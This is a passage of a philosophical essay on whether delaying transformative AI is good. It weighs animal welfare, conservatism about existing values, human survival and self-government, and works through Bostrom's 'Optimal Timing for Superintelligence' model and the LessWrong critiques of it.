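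| Who counts | Value of the year (billions of units) |
|---|---|
| Humans only | +8 |
| Humans and farmed land animals, with a welfare range of a tenth | +5 |
| Humans and farmed land animals, with a welfare range of a third | −2 |
| The same, plus farmed fish with a welfare range of a twentieth | −7 |

The totals are no more reliable than their assumptions, but they show how easily the sign changes. The total for humans alone could also turn negative. Suppose the 8 billion units consist of 12 billion units of happiness minus 4 billion of suffering. Someone who thinks suffering matters three times as much as happiness would get a total of zero, and someone who gives suffering even more weight would get a negative total.

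Wild animals make the account even less certain. Fishing fleets catch more than a trillion wild fish a year, and 10¹⁸ or more insects may be alive at any time. If each insect's life mattered eight billionths as much as a human's, insects together would matter as much as humanity. Many species produce huge numbers of young that soon die, but nobody knows how much those young suffer, or whether insects feel anything. Anyone who gives insects even a tiny weight therefore can't say with confidence whether another year of the present world is good or bad.

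### Does a bad present favour haste?

A negative total is a reason to hurry only if transformative AI would end the suffering. If farming carries on as before once AI arrives, a hen that spends 2035 in a cage will be there whether AI arrives that year or in 2036.

The same is true over the whole of history if the end date is fixed. A year's delay replaces a year of farming after AI with a year of farming before it, which makes no difference if farming is equally bad in both. If the end date also moves a year later, the delay adds a year of farming, along with a year of everything else.

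AI might also make farming worse, by increasing the number of animals or by keeping them in harsher conditions. Let a year of today's farming be worth −1. Suppose there is a chance q that AI ends farming for good, and that farming otherwise becomes worse by a fraction g. With a fixed end, a year of delay changes the welfare of farmed animals by

(1 − q)(1 + g) − 1

Delay is good for farmed animals if AI is unlikely to end farming and likely to make it much worse. A slow transition doesn't affect the calculation much. If replacing farms took ten years after AI arrived, a one-year delay would still add only one year of farming, not ten. The delay would add no farming if farming were going to end on a fixed date for reasons unrelated to AI.

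Anyone who wants transformative AI sooner only because the present is bad also has to explain why an AI that killed everyone wouldn't count as a success, since it would presumably end animal farming. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes three positions on such an extinction. On equivalence views, it is bad only because of how it happens, for example because people die painfully. On further-loss views, it is also bad because whatever would have come afterwards is lost. On pro-extinctionist views, it would be better if humanity no longer existed.

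Few people who worry about farmed animals want humanity to go extinct. Most hope for a good future without factory farms. Their case for reaching transformative AI sooner therefore depends on whether humanity gets to that future and how good it is, and we can't determine either from how bad the present is.

### Would advanced AI end animal farming?

Animal advocates disagree about this. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, held an AGI & Animals Debate Week in March 2026 on the claim that if AGI goes well for humans, it will go well for animals.

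Much of the hope rests on cultivated meat, which producers grow from animal cells without slaughter. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete*, a Forum post, gives an 80% chance that transformative AI would make cultivated meat possible and, if it does, a 40% chance that this or a similar product would make up most of the world's meat. Together, these give a 32% chance that AI would make factory farms obsolete. The author calls the 40% a very intuitive guess, and the forecast assumes that humans as we know them still exist.

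The 40% is based on expected prices. If robots and better biology make cultivated meat cheap, they should make conventional meat cheap too. In a very rich world, a year's supply might cost $10 from animals and $10.25 from cells, so people would choose whichever they preferred. The post cites a figure that only 13% of consumers would prefer cultivated meat if it existed today. Commenters disagreed, saying that producers might switch anyway to avoid disease outbreaks and slaughterhouses, and that cultivated meat could be safer to eat.

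*The future will be weirder than that* rejects this picture. It argues that either AI progress slows down or superintelligence changes the world so radically that factory farming can't survive. A civilisation with self-replicating space probes could easily make meat without animals, and today's farming lobbies and food regulations would no longer have any force. On this view, forecasts that combine revolutionary AI with familiar politics are incoherent.

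That may be right about superintelligence, but a change only as large as the industrial revolution could still leave humans in charge and eating meat. The industrial revolution eventually made animal farming much larger and more intensive.

The formula's result depends heavily on how likely AI is to end farming. If the chance is 32%, a year of delay reduces the expected harm to farmed animals as long as farming would become at least 47% worse in the cases where AI doesn't end it. According to a comment on the first post, one defender of the opposing view is 99% certain that AI would end factory farming. At that probability, delay would help farmed animals only if farming in the remaining 1% of cases were about a hundred times as bad as today's. That isn't absurd, since some advocates fear that farming could spread to many planets.

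Farming could also become kinder. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* points out that animals suffer largely because treating them well costs money, and this cost would shrink relative to people's wealth. The animals might even have lives worth living. But it notes that people already decline many cheap improvements. *AI does not absolve us of helping animals* cites a similar worry from Lewis Bollard, an animal welfare advocate, who thinks that farmers might use better technology to farm more intensively and that cultural and political barriers to substitutes would remain.

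Farming may also change during the wait. In Rethink Priorities' *AI and Cultivated Meat*, Moulange and McAuliffe (2026) reviewed how current and near-term AI tools affect cultivated meat. They found that AI could speed up much of the science, such as designing the nutrient liquid in which cells grow, but that companies keep the necessary data secret. They saw little sign that AI would help with political bans or public distrust. Conventional meat producers can use the same tools and have more data and money, so the net effect on farming is unclear. The forecast covers about five years and assumes that transformative AI doesn't arrive by then, so it is a better guide to farming during a delay than after one.

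There is even less information about wild animals. Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that studies their welfare, describes its ideas about transformative AI as very early.

Someone can be confident that AI would end farming and still not want AI sooner. *The future will be weirder than that* tentatively suggests that campaigning for a pause may be the best thing animal advocates can do. It argues that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill all life on Earth and that an aligned one might care about animals, so getting alignment right matters most.

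### Keeping what already exists

So far, we have treated the value of a year as a sum of welfare. Some philosophers think we also have reason to keep particular valuable things even when we could replace them with better ones. For example, a town might reasonably keep its old library even if a new building on the site would be somewhat better.

Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value" on two main grounds. We can value a thing as the particular thing it is, not just for the amount of value in it. We can also value it because of its special relation to us, as people value their own home or local dialect. He adds, more briefly, that we should accept some things as given and not try to shape everything to our wishes.

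Other philosophers question how much of this is new. Sass argues that someone who wants to maximise value can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting a thing's history as part of its value. The old library may then be the more valuable building. But Sass also thinks our reason to preserve historically significant things may be stronger than their value would suggest. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) argues that Cohen's examples don't favour his thesis over standard theories, but that a different example does for people who share his attitude.

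In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) distinguishes three ways to justify the bias and finds problems with two of them. He thinks the third, which he calls object-affecting conservatism, could solve those problems. It resembles person-affecting ethics but applies to valuable objects as well as people.

Cohen was not writing about when AI should arrive, so applying his argument to that question extends it. Transformative AI could replace much that people value, including professions, local customs and the usual course of a human life. Delaying it by a year would preserve these things for another year. The bias doesn't require them to be better than their replacements, so it could give people who expect a wonderful future some reason to wait.

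It is hard to say how strong this reason is. Cohen's bias is not absolute, as a review of his book *Finding Oneself in the Other* explains. In an early draft, which Harry (2007) discusses in *The Truth in Conservatism*, Cohen declined to say how much weight it should have against other considerations. If existing things counted for 50% more than their replacements, that would be enough to reject a replacement that is 20% better, but not one that is ten times better, and supporters of fast AI progress expect enormous gains.

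The present world also loses people, languages and species every year. If we should value anything as the particular thing it is, we should value the people alive now, and AI that cured their diseases would help keep them alive. Cohen's bias could therefore favour developing AI quickly for medicine and cautiously elsewhere.

The bias mainly supports continuity. If a valued custom would disappear when AI arrived, a year's delay would give it only one more year, while a transition that left room for it could preserve it for centuries. Someone who believes that AI is bound to destroy such things has a reason to want a very long delay, or no transition at all.

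### The survival of humanity

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks you to imagine learning that everyone on Earth will die thirty days after your natural death. Your own life would be no shorter, but he thinks people in this situation would lose interest in much of what they now do, such as looking for a cure for cancer. He concludes that many of our activities matter to us partly because we expect other people to live after us.

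Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, asks why we should want humanity to last. One answer is that more happy people would then exist. Frick contrasts this with the idea that humanity is valuable for its own sake (it has "final value") and that the right response to that value is to try to sustain it. On the second view, someone can care about survival without thinking there is a reason to create as many happy people as possible. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, connects Frick's view with Cohen's, since both can treat humanity as something valuable that already exists and should be conserved.

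Scheffler's and Frick's arguments both give a reason to prevent extinction, but neither concerns the date of transformative AI. If two worlds have the same chance of survival, the arguments don't obviously favour the one in which AI arrives a year later. Scheffler's argument might support a long and credible delay if fear of AI were making people give up on projects that take decades, but a single year would hardly restore their confidence.

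Frick's argument depends on what it means for humanity to survive. *‘Humanity’* notes that he leaves this open at the end of his paper, and suggests that people seem to think of humanity more as a corporate body than as the sum of all living humans. A corporate body can outlast all its members, so humanity might survive even if the kind of beings that belong to it changed completely.

This could matter if AI goes well. In the comments on *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete*, one person wrote that most people in AI safety are resigned to biological humans disappearing even in the most optimistic scenarios. Another thought some humans would remain, and the first agreed that many people expect humans to live on much as the Amish do today, without being a major force in the world.

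If minds that inherit our culture would count as humanity, its survival requires continuity through the transition to transformative AI, and the date of that transition hardly matters. If only biological humans count, and AI would lead to their disappearance, then each year of delay prolongs humanity's existence by a year. But our species is already around 300,000 years old, so one more year adds very little if what matters is that humanity exists, and not how many good years it contains.

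### Running our own affairs

Delay would also prolong the period in which people make their own decisions and do most of the world's intellectual work. *The future will be weirder than that* predicts that AGI would shape the future even if humans kept formal control, because humans would rely on it for most of the work. A parliament might still vote, but on proposals that no member could have written or properly checked. Someone who values self-government for its own sake could regret this even if AGI made government better.

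A year of delay gives people another year of self-government, to the extent that they have it now. Many live under dictatorships and have little of it. How the delay is achieved also matters, because if the United States and China imposed a halt on other countries, those countries would lose their say in a major decision.

If people could keep real authority after AI arrives, for example by reserving certain decisions for themselves and accepting somewhat worse results, what matters is whether they set up those arrangements. If they couldn't, the argument supports postponing AI for as long as possible. A public that understood the consequences might also choose to hand over some of its power, which would itself be an act of self-government.

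Human achievement gives a more direct reason to wait. If an AI is the first to discover a theorem, no human ever can be, so a longer wait would leave more first discoveries to people. Two mathematicians who are a year away from a proof after decades of work could lose something valuable if an AI published it tomorrow, even if everyone else gained.

But many achievements don't require people to be the best at something or the first to do it. People still play chess seriously, although computers have beaten the best human players for decades, and a runner can be proud of finishing a marathon even though a car would be faster. These activities could continue after transformative AI, so they give little reason to delay it.

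The case for waiting is strongest where being first matters and nobody urgently needs the result. It is much weaker in medicine. A researcher might prefer to find a cure without AI, but a patient who would die waiting for it has a much stronger reason to want it sooner.

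## What does a year of delay do for people alive today?

About 170,000 people die every day. On the total view, their deaths count for very little compared with the future at stake, but they matter far more if only people who already exist count. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long those people should want to wait for AI. Unlike in his astronomical waste argument, he leaves out future generations, and he also leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens and digital minds. In the discussion below the online version, he wrote that he wouldn't endorse this narrow perspective all things considered, but that it may be one component of a better view.

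### Now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without superintelligence, an average person has about 40 years left, since life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He supposes that medicine developed with superintelligence could hold everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average.

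If x is the risk that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If life after AI were also twice as good, the threshold would be 98.6%. It depends heavily on the medical benefits, though. If AI extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, launching would raise life expectancy only at a risk below 33%.

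The threshold marks where life expectancy breaks even, which is different from where a gamble becomes acceptable. One commenter compared the launch with killing 97% of humanity for certain and giving the remaining 3% another 1,400 years each. Average life expectancy would be the same as for a launch with a 97% risk of killing everyone, yet most people would find the trade appalling. Bostrom replied that the model is only meant to show when life expectancy goes up, and that there may be other reasons to object to killing people by lottery.

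The threshold also depends on what would happen if a launch failed. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would let people tolerate a higher chance of misalignment. But failure could also be worse than death, and another commenter worried about permanent servitude under whoever controlled the AI. If failure meant living 1,400 years, each as bad as an ordinary year is good, launching would raise expected welfare only if the risk of failure were below about 49%.

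### Choosing a date

If the risk falls over time, launching later may be better than launching now or never. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. A more skilful surgeon may become available, but the patient could die in the meantime. His timing model gives a person's expected remaining years of life if AI launches t years from now:

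E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The symbols have the following meanings:

- m₀ is the yearly death rate before AI, 1/40 or 2.5%.
- m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400.
- p₀ is the risk that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk.

The first part of the formula is the number of years a person can expect to live before the launch. The second part is the chance of being alive at the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow.

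Safety progress is proportional. If it removes 10% of the risk each year, a risk of 20% falls to 18% after one year and 16.2% after two. (The corresponding r is about 0.105, because the formula treats the decline as continuous.)

Setting the derivative of E(t) to zero gives the best launch date. We can express the result as a rule: launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If safety progress cuts the existential risk from launching transformative AI by 10% a year, people alive today should want to launch once the risk falls to 18.6%. If it starts at 5%, they should want to launch immediately. If it starts at 20%, the best wait is about eight months, and if it starts at 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years.

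Slower progress doesn't necessarily justify a longer wait. If safety work removes only 1% of the risk each year, the rule accepts a launch at a risk of 69%, because further waiting would achieve so little. With 50% progress a year, it requires the risk to fall to 3.4%, but even from a starting risk of 50% this takes less than four years. The longest waits therefore come from a very high starting risk combined with slow but useful progress. For a 95% risk and 1% progress, the formula gives about 31 years. (The published table has 14.3 years, a misprint that a commenter found by coding the model.)

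Another commenter worried that anyone who reran the model each year would postpone the launch forever, since the model counts only people alive at the time. This doesn't follow if safety keeps improving, because the actual risk falls while the acceptable risk stays the same. If the best wait is three years now, it will be two years a year later.

### The value of one more year

Bostrom uses the model to find the best date and doesn't calculate the value of a single year of delay. We can derive it from his formula, though, as the rate of change of E(t) at t = 0:

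1 − 35(1 − p₀) + 1,400rp₀

The 1 is the year itself, which people live whether or not the later launch succeeds. The middle term is the loss from postponement. Each year, one person in 40 dies and, if the launch would have gone well, misses 1,400 years of life, which averages 35 years per person across the population. The last term is the risk effect. The model has no preparation effect because it assumes that life after AI is equally good whenever it begins.

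Suppose the risk is 20% and waiting doesn't reduce it. With a year of delay, each person then gains one year of life and loses 28, a net loss of 27 life-years. On these assumptions, delay that doesn't reduce the risk is very bad for people alive today.

A year of delay harms only the people who die during it. Those who survive still get their full 1,400 years, starting a year later. Their lives also end a year later, as in the "moving end" case for humanity's history.

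With no safety progress, delay is good for the average person only if the risk is above 97%, or above 33% if AI extends remaining life only to 60 years. These thresholds are the same as in the choice between now and never, because people in the model who survive a year of waiting still have an average of 40 years left. They face the same choice again each year, so if waiting is right the first time, it is right every time after that.

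If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, the risk effect is worth about 29.5 life-years, which turns the net loss of 27 into a gain of about 2.5. But delay still has to reduce risk far more to be worthwhile here than on the total view, because a year of delay loses about one fortieth of the expected life after AI, compared with about a billionth of a billion-year future.

### Impatience, better lives and diminishing returns

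So far, a year of life in the year 3000 has counted as much as a year now. To allow for impatience, Bostrom also discounts later years at 1.5%, 3% and 5% annually. At 3%, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 present years, and an ordinary 40 years are worth about 18. At that rate, superintelligence less than doubles the value of a person's remaining life, instead of multiplying it by 35.

He also considers that life after AI might be better as well as longer, and that additional years might have diminishing returns. To model diminishing returns, he draws on health economics and supposes that the value of a life rises with its length to the power of 0.74. Doubling a person's remaining years then makes them only 1.67 times as valuable, which is why someone might refuse a coin flip between a doubled lifespan and immediate death.

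The table shows how these changes affect the results. The waits come from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and assume that safety work removes 10% of the risk each year. The break-even risks follow from the paper's formulas and compare launching now with never launching.

| Assumptions | Break-even risk | Best wait from 20% risk | Best wait from 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All life-years count equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
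| 3% discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 3% discount rate, life after AI twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| The same, with diminishing returns | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |
| 3% discount rate, life after AI ten times as good | 94% | None | 4.1 years |

Discounting makes by far the largest difference to the 97% threshold. For someone who discounts at 3% and doesn't expect life to get better, a year of delay at constant risk is good if the risk is above 44%. Bostrom is right that many of the optimal delays remain fairly short under his adjustments, but the value of a delay at constant risk depends much more on the assumptions. Someone who puts the risk at 50% could see a year of such delay as a large loss or a modest gain, depending only on how much they discount the future.

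Diminishing returns have less effect. Without discounting or better lives, they lower the break-even risk only from 97% to 93%, because 1,400 years are still about 14 times as valuable as 40. One commenter, who thought few people want to live for centuries, raised the more extreme case in which life extension has no value at all. With life expectancy still at 40 years, the break-even risk would be 50% if AI made life twice as good and zero if it made life no better.

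Impatience can also be a reason to hurry, because waiting postpones the better life after AI. At a 50% risk with 10% progress a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the best wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years if life after AI is twice as good as now, but lengthens it from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life is no better. When progress is slow, impatience can favour waiting even if life after AI is twice as good. At an 80% risk with 1% progress a year, the same increase lengthens the best wait from about 22 to 31 years.

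With a 3% discount rate and 10% annual progress on safety, some delay is worthwhile if the risk of a failed launch is above 34%, no matter how good life after AI would be. This is because a better future increases the loss from a failed launch as well as the loss from dying while waiting.

### How many people would die waiting?

The model's constant death rate of 2.5% a year simplifies the mathematics but greatly overstates deaths in the next few years. It implies about 205 million deaths a year among 8.2 billion people. The actual number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day, which is a rate of 0.76%. Both rates are compatible with an average of 40 remaining years because most people die old, whereas people in the model face the same risk of death at every age.

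At the actual death rate, the loss from the first year of postponement falls from 28 life-years per person to about 8.5 (0.0076 × 1,400 × 0.8). At a constant 20% risk, the net loss from a year of delay falls from 27 life-years to about 7.5, which is still large but less than a third of the loss in the original model.

If waiting doesn't make AI safer, the risk above which a year of delay is good for the average person also falls, from 97% to about 91%. Launching now is still better than never launching at any risk up to 97%, because that comparison depends only on the two averages, 40 and 1,400 years. So at a risk of 94%, people would do better to wait a year than to launch now, but better to launch now than never. They could wait while few of them were dying and launch once they were older.

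Using the actual death rate in the rule for when to launch has a more striking effect on the best launch date. With progress cutting the risk by 10% a year, the acceptable risk falls from 18.6% to about 6%, so the best wait from a starting risk of 20% grows from eight months to around 11 years. The 11-year figure is slightly too high, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. But even at a death rate of 1%, the best wait would be over eight years.

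For delays of several decades, the error goes the other way, because the yearly death rate of people alive today will rise far above 2.5% as they reach old age. The model therefore overstates the harm of short delays and can understate the harm of very long ones. It also averages over everyone, although an 85-year-old and a teenager have very different reasons to hurry.

A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gave another reason not to rely too heavily on the eight-month figure. With an initial risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, launching after eight months gives a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. If people were willing to give up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations, they could wait about 11 years, when the risk would have fallen to about 6%, and still expect to live for another 1,008. The real sacrifice would be smaller, because this calculation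 keeps the exaggerated death rate. Existing people can therefore wait much longer than the selfish optimum and lose a fairly small share of what they hope to gain, provided that safety keeps improving.

### What if AI doesn't cure ageing soon?

All these results depend on advanced AI greatly lengthening people's lives. Bostrom calls the figure of 1,400 years conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent many accidents and diseases that kill young adults. In the later discussion, he said he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate his point. He doesn't estimate how likely superintelligence is to cure ageing, or how long this would take.

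In Bostrom's model, the death rate falls on the day of the launch. But he doubts that AI systems just short of AGI would reduce mortality quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then have to reach people around the world. Superintelligence might shorten this process, but some of the same obstacles could remain after the launch.

A slow cure weakens the argument somewhat, but the argument still holds. Suppose everyone who is still alive 20 years after a successful launch gets another 1,400 years of life. At the model's death rate, about 61% of people would live long enough to benefit, and launching now would still be better than never launching as long as the risk was below about 95%. Delaying AI by a year would still delay the cure by a year, and the people who died in the last year before it arrived would miss out.

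The possibility that there is no cure reduces the cost of delay much more. Suppose that AI cures ageing with probability k, and that otherwise the survivors of the launch live out ordinary lives. At a constant 20% risk and today's death rate, a year of delay changes expected life by about

0.2 − 7.7k years

The 0.2 comes from the cases in which AI kills everyone, because people live a year longer first. If a cure is certain, the delay makes each person lose 7.5 life-years on average. If the probability of a cure is 10%, the loss is about 0.6, and at about 2.6% the gain and loss cancel out. A delay that leaves the risk unchanged is therefore probably bad for people alive today unless a cure is very unlikely, but the loss could easily be a small fraction of the 27 life-years in the original model.

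More modest medical progress could even make the delay a gain. The 33% threshold still assumes some rejuvenation, because everyone who survives the launch gets an average of 60 more years, whatever their age. Suppose instead that AI adds 20 years to the life of everyone alive at the launch, without making anyone younger. Survivors of a successful launch then gain nothing from having waited, because they would have lived through that year anyway. The delay gives people an extra year only if AI would have killed them, and each person who dies waiting for a launch that would have succeeded loses 20 years. At today's death rate, the delay benefits the average person if the risk is above only about 13%.

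The benefits also have to reach most people. One commenter suggested that only billionaires might live for 1,400 years. If 3,000 people received the treatment, humanity's average life expectancy would rise by about four hours. If a random tenth of the population received it, launching now would still give a higher average life expectancy than never launching, at a risk of up to 77%, but most people would bear that risk without gaining any extra years.

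Another objection is that AI may not be the only way to extend life. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the paper models many rates of safety progress without estimating the chance that biotechnology will slow ageing in the next few decades. Others proposed cryonics, preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would be a reason to wait longer for AI. He thought existing preservation methods had some chance of working, but noted that hardly anyone uses them.

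His paper gives an example of how much this could matter. If medicine were going to cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, people might prefer to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because their risk of dying in that time would be lower than in ten years at current death rates. If ordinary medicine had already brought the death rate down to 1 in 1,400, the main drawback of waiting would disappear. A year of delay at a constant 20% risk would then be good for people alive today unless life after AI were more than 25% better than life before it.

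## If only actual people count, is sooner always better?

What Bostrom calls the person-affecting perspective is only one of several person-affecting views, which disagree about people born later. Three of them matter for the timing of AI:

- On presentism, only people alive when we make the choice count. Bostrom's model takes this view.
- On necessitarianism, only people who will exist whatever we choose count.
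- On what we can call neutrality, everyone who ever lives counts, but creating a happy person is neither good nor bad in itself.

Frick defends a view close to neutrality in *Conditional Reasons and the Procreation Asymmetry* (2020) by comparing creating people to making promises. We should keep the promises we make, but we have no reason to make promises just to keep them. Similarly, we may have reason to make people's lives go well if they exist, but no reason to create them for the sake of their happiness.

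### A child born during the delay

Suppose humanity can launch AI now or in five years, and that a girl called Mira is born in the third year of the delay. Around 650 million other children would be born in those five years.

On presentism, Mira doesn't count when we decide today. If the later launch killed her at age two, her death would not count against our plan. Yet by the launch date she would be alive, and presentists would then have to give her the same weight as anyone else.

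Necessitarians ignore her too, because she exists only if we delay. They differ from presentists about people who will be born before the decision has any effect. Suppose governments decide in 2026 whether AI will arrive in 2035 or 2040, and nobody else finds out until 2035. More than a billion people would be born in the meantime whatever the governments chose, so they count for necessitarians but not for presentists. If the governments announced their decision, it would soon start to affect who was born, and the two views would count almost the same people.

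Neutrality implies that Mira's happy life is no reason to delay, but if she is going to exist, her interests matter to every later choice that affects her. In the fourth year, for instance, people might have to decide whether to launch on schedule or wait for a safer system. Mira would then be a healthy one-year-old with a lot to gain from waiting.

In a well-known objection to neutrality, a couple could have a child with a good life, have the same child with a wonderful life, or have no child. If having the child is exactly as good as having none in both cases, the two lives must be equally good, which is false. Defenders usually reply that creating a happy person doesn't make the world better or worse, but doesn't leave it exactly as good either. That avoids the contradiction but makes it harder to say how much a delay is worth.

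### Different dates, different people

Parfit described a further difficulty, the non-identity problem, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Parfit asks how many of us would still have been born if nobody had invented railways and cars. A five-year delay to AI would presumably change the identity of nearly everyone born in later generations.

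Suppose humanity uses those five years to build better institutions, and people born in 2100 have better lives as a result. Those people would never have existed without the delay, so it hasn't made them better off than they would otherwise have been. On a strict person-affecting view, postponement and the preparation it allows can neither benefit nor harm people conceived later, so only the effects on people who exist either way count.

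Those effects could include preparation if AI greatly extends life, because people alive now would then spend centuries in the world they had prepared. At a constant 20% risk and today's death rate, each person would lose about 7.5 life-years on average from a year of delay. Preparation during that year would make up for the loss if it made life after AI just 0.7% better over 1,400 years.

Parfit argued that if equally many people will live either way, it is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than those who would have lived, even if they are different people. Meacham's *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* (2012) gets a similar result within a person-affecting theory. The theory pairs people in one outcome with counterparts in the other, so someone can count as worse off than a counterpart who is a different person.

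If we combine this idea with neutrality, the case for speed can disappear, even though extinction still wouldn't count as a loss to people who never exist. Suppose humanity survives and its future contains 10³² years of human life, Bostrom's biological estimate for the supercluster. A lasting improvement of one part in a trillion would then be worth 10²⁰ years of life, more than a billion times what people alive today lose from a year's delay. Someone who cares only about actual people could therefore consider such an improvement far more important than an earlier cure for ageing, though whether a delay would produce one is a separate question.

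### Each generation has its own best date

Presentism also gives different answers as the population changes. Suppose that launching AI today would carry an 80% risk and that safety work removes 3% of the remaining risk each year. The death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. If it reaches 1.5% a year in three decades, then under the rule from Bostrom's model they should accept a risk of 31%. The risk will have fallen to about that level by then, so the best plan for today's population is to launch in roughly 30 years.

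But billions of younger people will also be alive by then. If the whole population's death rate is 1%, the same rule allows a risk of only 23%, so the launch would have to wait another ten years. The plan that was best for people alive today would no longer be best for those alive on the launch date, even if nobody had learned anything unexpected about AI.

Bostrom describes a similar danger in a footnote. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have its own reasons to wait for decades. He expects competition to prevent endless delay, but worries more about cases where one dominant developer or an international body controls the date.

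Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, where Bostrom posted the paper, objected that earlier generations following this reasoning would have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Suppose an earlier generation with 40 years left to live had found an elixir with a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years and a 95% chance of killing everyone. Using it would have raised their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 70, and we would almost certainly not exist. Anyone who thinks they should have refused it must care about something besides the life expectancy of people alive at the time.

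Habryka compared the person-affecting stance to the attitude of someone willing to kill others to avoid dying. Another commenter thought this was unfair, because some people who devote much of their lives to helping others sincerely hold such views. They think altruism means helping people who exist, and that creating more happy people is something else. This answers the charge of selfishness but doesn't address the elixir example.

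### Would a launch be worse than killing most people?

The commenter who compared a launch at 97% risk with killing 97% of people for certain also argued that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should consider the launch worse. The 3% who survive the killing (about 240 million people) could have descendants, while a failed launch leaves nobody. On this argument, anyone who considers the killing monstrous should think the same of the launch.

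Bostrom replied that his later models include more of the relevant factors than the simple one behind the 97% figure. The commenter pointed out that launching at high risk can be optimal under those models too. For instance, with a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 5% a year, the optimal launch time in the basic timing model comes when the risk is still 32%.

Bostrom also suggested two moral differences. Killing people may be worse than allowing technology to progress, even if the consequences are equally bad. And a lottery leaves some people dead and others with enormously long lives, which is a reason against it for people who care about equality of outcomes.

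The first difference may excuse a bystander, but a company does more than allow progress when it launches a system it believes has a 32% chance of killing everyone. The second difference is real, but egalitarians would have to value equality very highly to prefer a gamble in which everyone probably dies. The strongest reason to treat the two cases differently is that everyone might agree to a gamble in advance. But everyone could also agree to a random lottery, so this reason justifies the launch only for someone who would accept the lottery on the same terms.

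### What people want besides longer lives

Jan Kulveit, another commenter, objected that the analysis leaves out much of what living people care about. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. A person-affecting view can count these wishes, since the people who have them exist.

Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because a grandparent may want AI to wait for a grandchild's sake, while younger people may want it sooner to save their parents. Some people want to live in a world they can understand, and he replied that AI could help by explaining things better and that most people already don't understand how most devices work. He admitted leaving out the wish for humanity to survive, which he said belonged in a separate analysis of existential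 risk.

That omission matters most. Suppose someone values humanity's survival as much as w additional years of their own life, and that humanity would survive if nobody ever launched AI. Launching is then better than never launching only if the risk is below

1,360 / (1,400 + w)

When w is zero, the threshold is the familiar 97%. It falls to 49% if humanity's survival is worth 1,400 years to them, and to 12% if it is worth 10,000 years.

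The commenter who worked out how much longer people could wait if they gave up a tenth of their life expectancy did the same for the whole of Bostrom's basic table of launch dates. Every launch moved back by at least four years, and many by 10 to 20. If people would give up half, the delays were at least 28 years. (If waiting doesn't make AI any safer, of course, the sacrifice achieves nothing.)

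One commenter doubted that people care that much, pointing to falling birth rates, weak climate policy and a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. Habryka answered that governments plan for nuclear waste centuries ahead, and that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive still had a happy life. Bostrom thought that governments mostly serve current citizens and often leave debts to later ones.

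Both sides have evidence. As Habryka pointed out, caring less about future people than about current ones is very different from being indifferent to extinction, and the recalculation requires only a modest concern for the future. The evidence from spending and birth rates therefore counts more against the total view, which gives people in the distant future as much weight as people today, than against the recalculation.

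### Is the paper a case for haste?

Kulveit expected people to quote the paper as general support for acceleration and then retreat to its narrow assumptions when challenged. Bostrom called this plausible and said he had no particular talent for staying on message. He defended the project as the normal philosophical practice of working out what follows from a serious moral position without endorsing it. He had done the same in earlier papers for views that count future generations.

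Habryka complained that the paper doesn't keep to this conditional form. For example, it compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, without adding that this holds only on certain moral assumptions. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström makes a similar accusation. He thinks the stated restriction to existing people lets Bostrom disown the reckless policies that the paper seems to support. He also holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis now and leaving future generations for later, and the thought of policymakers relying on it gives him nightmares.

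Häggström notes that an immediate launch is sometimes optimal in the models even at a risk of 95%. In the basic timing model, this happens only if waiting makes AI hardly any safer. With 10% safety progress a year, the best choice in the same model at that risk is to wait more than 15 years, so anyone who believes AI is very dangerous and safety work is effective could cite it in favour of a long pause. The paper also says that it doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But its closing advice is to move quickly towards AGI and then perhaps pause briefly before deploying it. Readers will probably remember that advice better than the assumptions, so Kulveit and Habryka were right that the assumptions needed more prominence.

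### The old, the ill and the young

Averages hide large conflicts of interest. We can apply the same timing rule to individuals who care only about their own remaining years, assuming that safety work removes 10% of the risk each year. The ages are rough figures for rich countries.

| Yearly chance of dying | Typical age | Risk at which launching is best for them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30 | 0.3% |
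| 1% | 60 | 8% |
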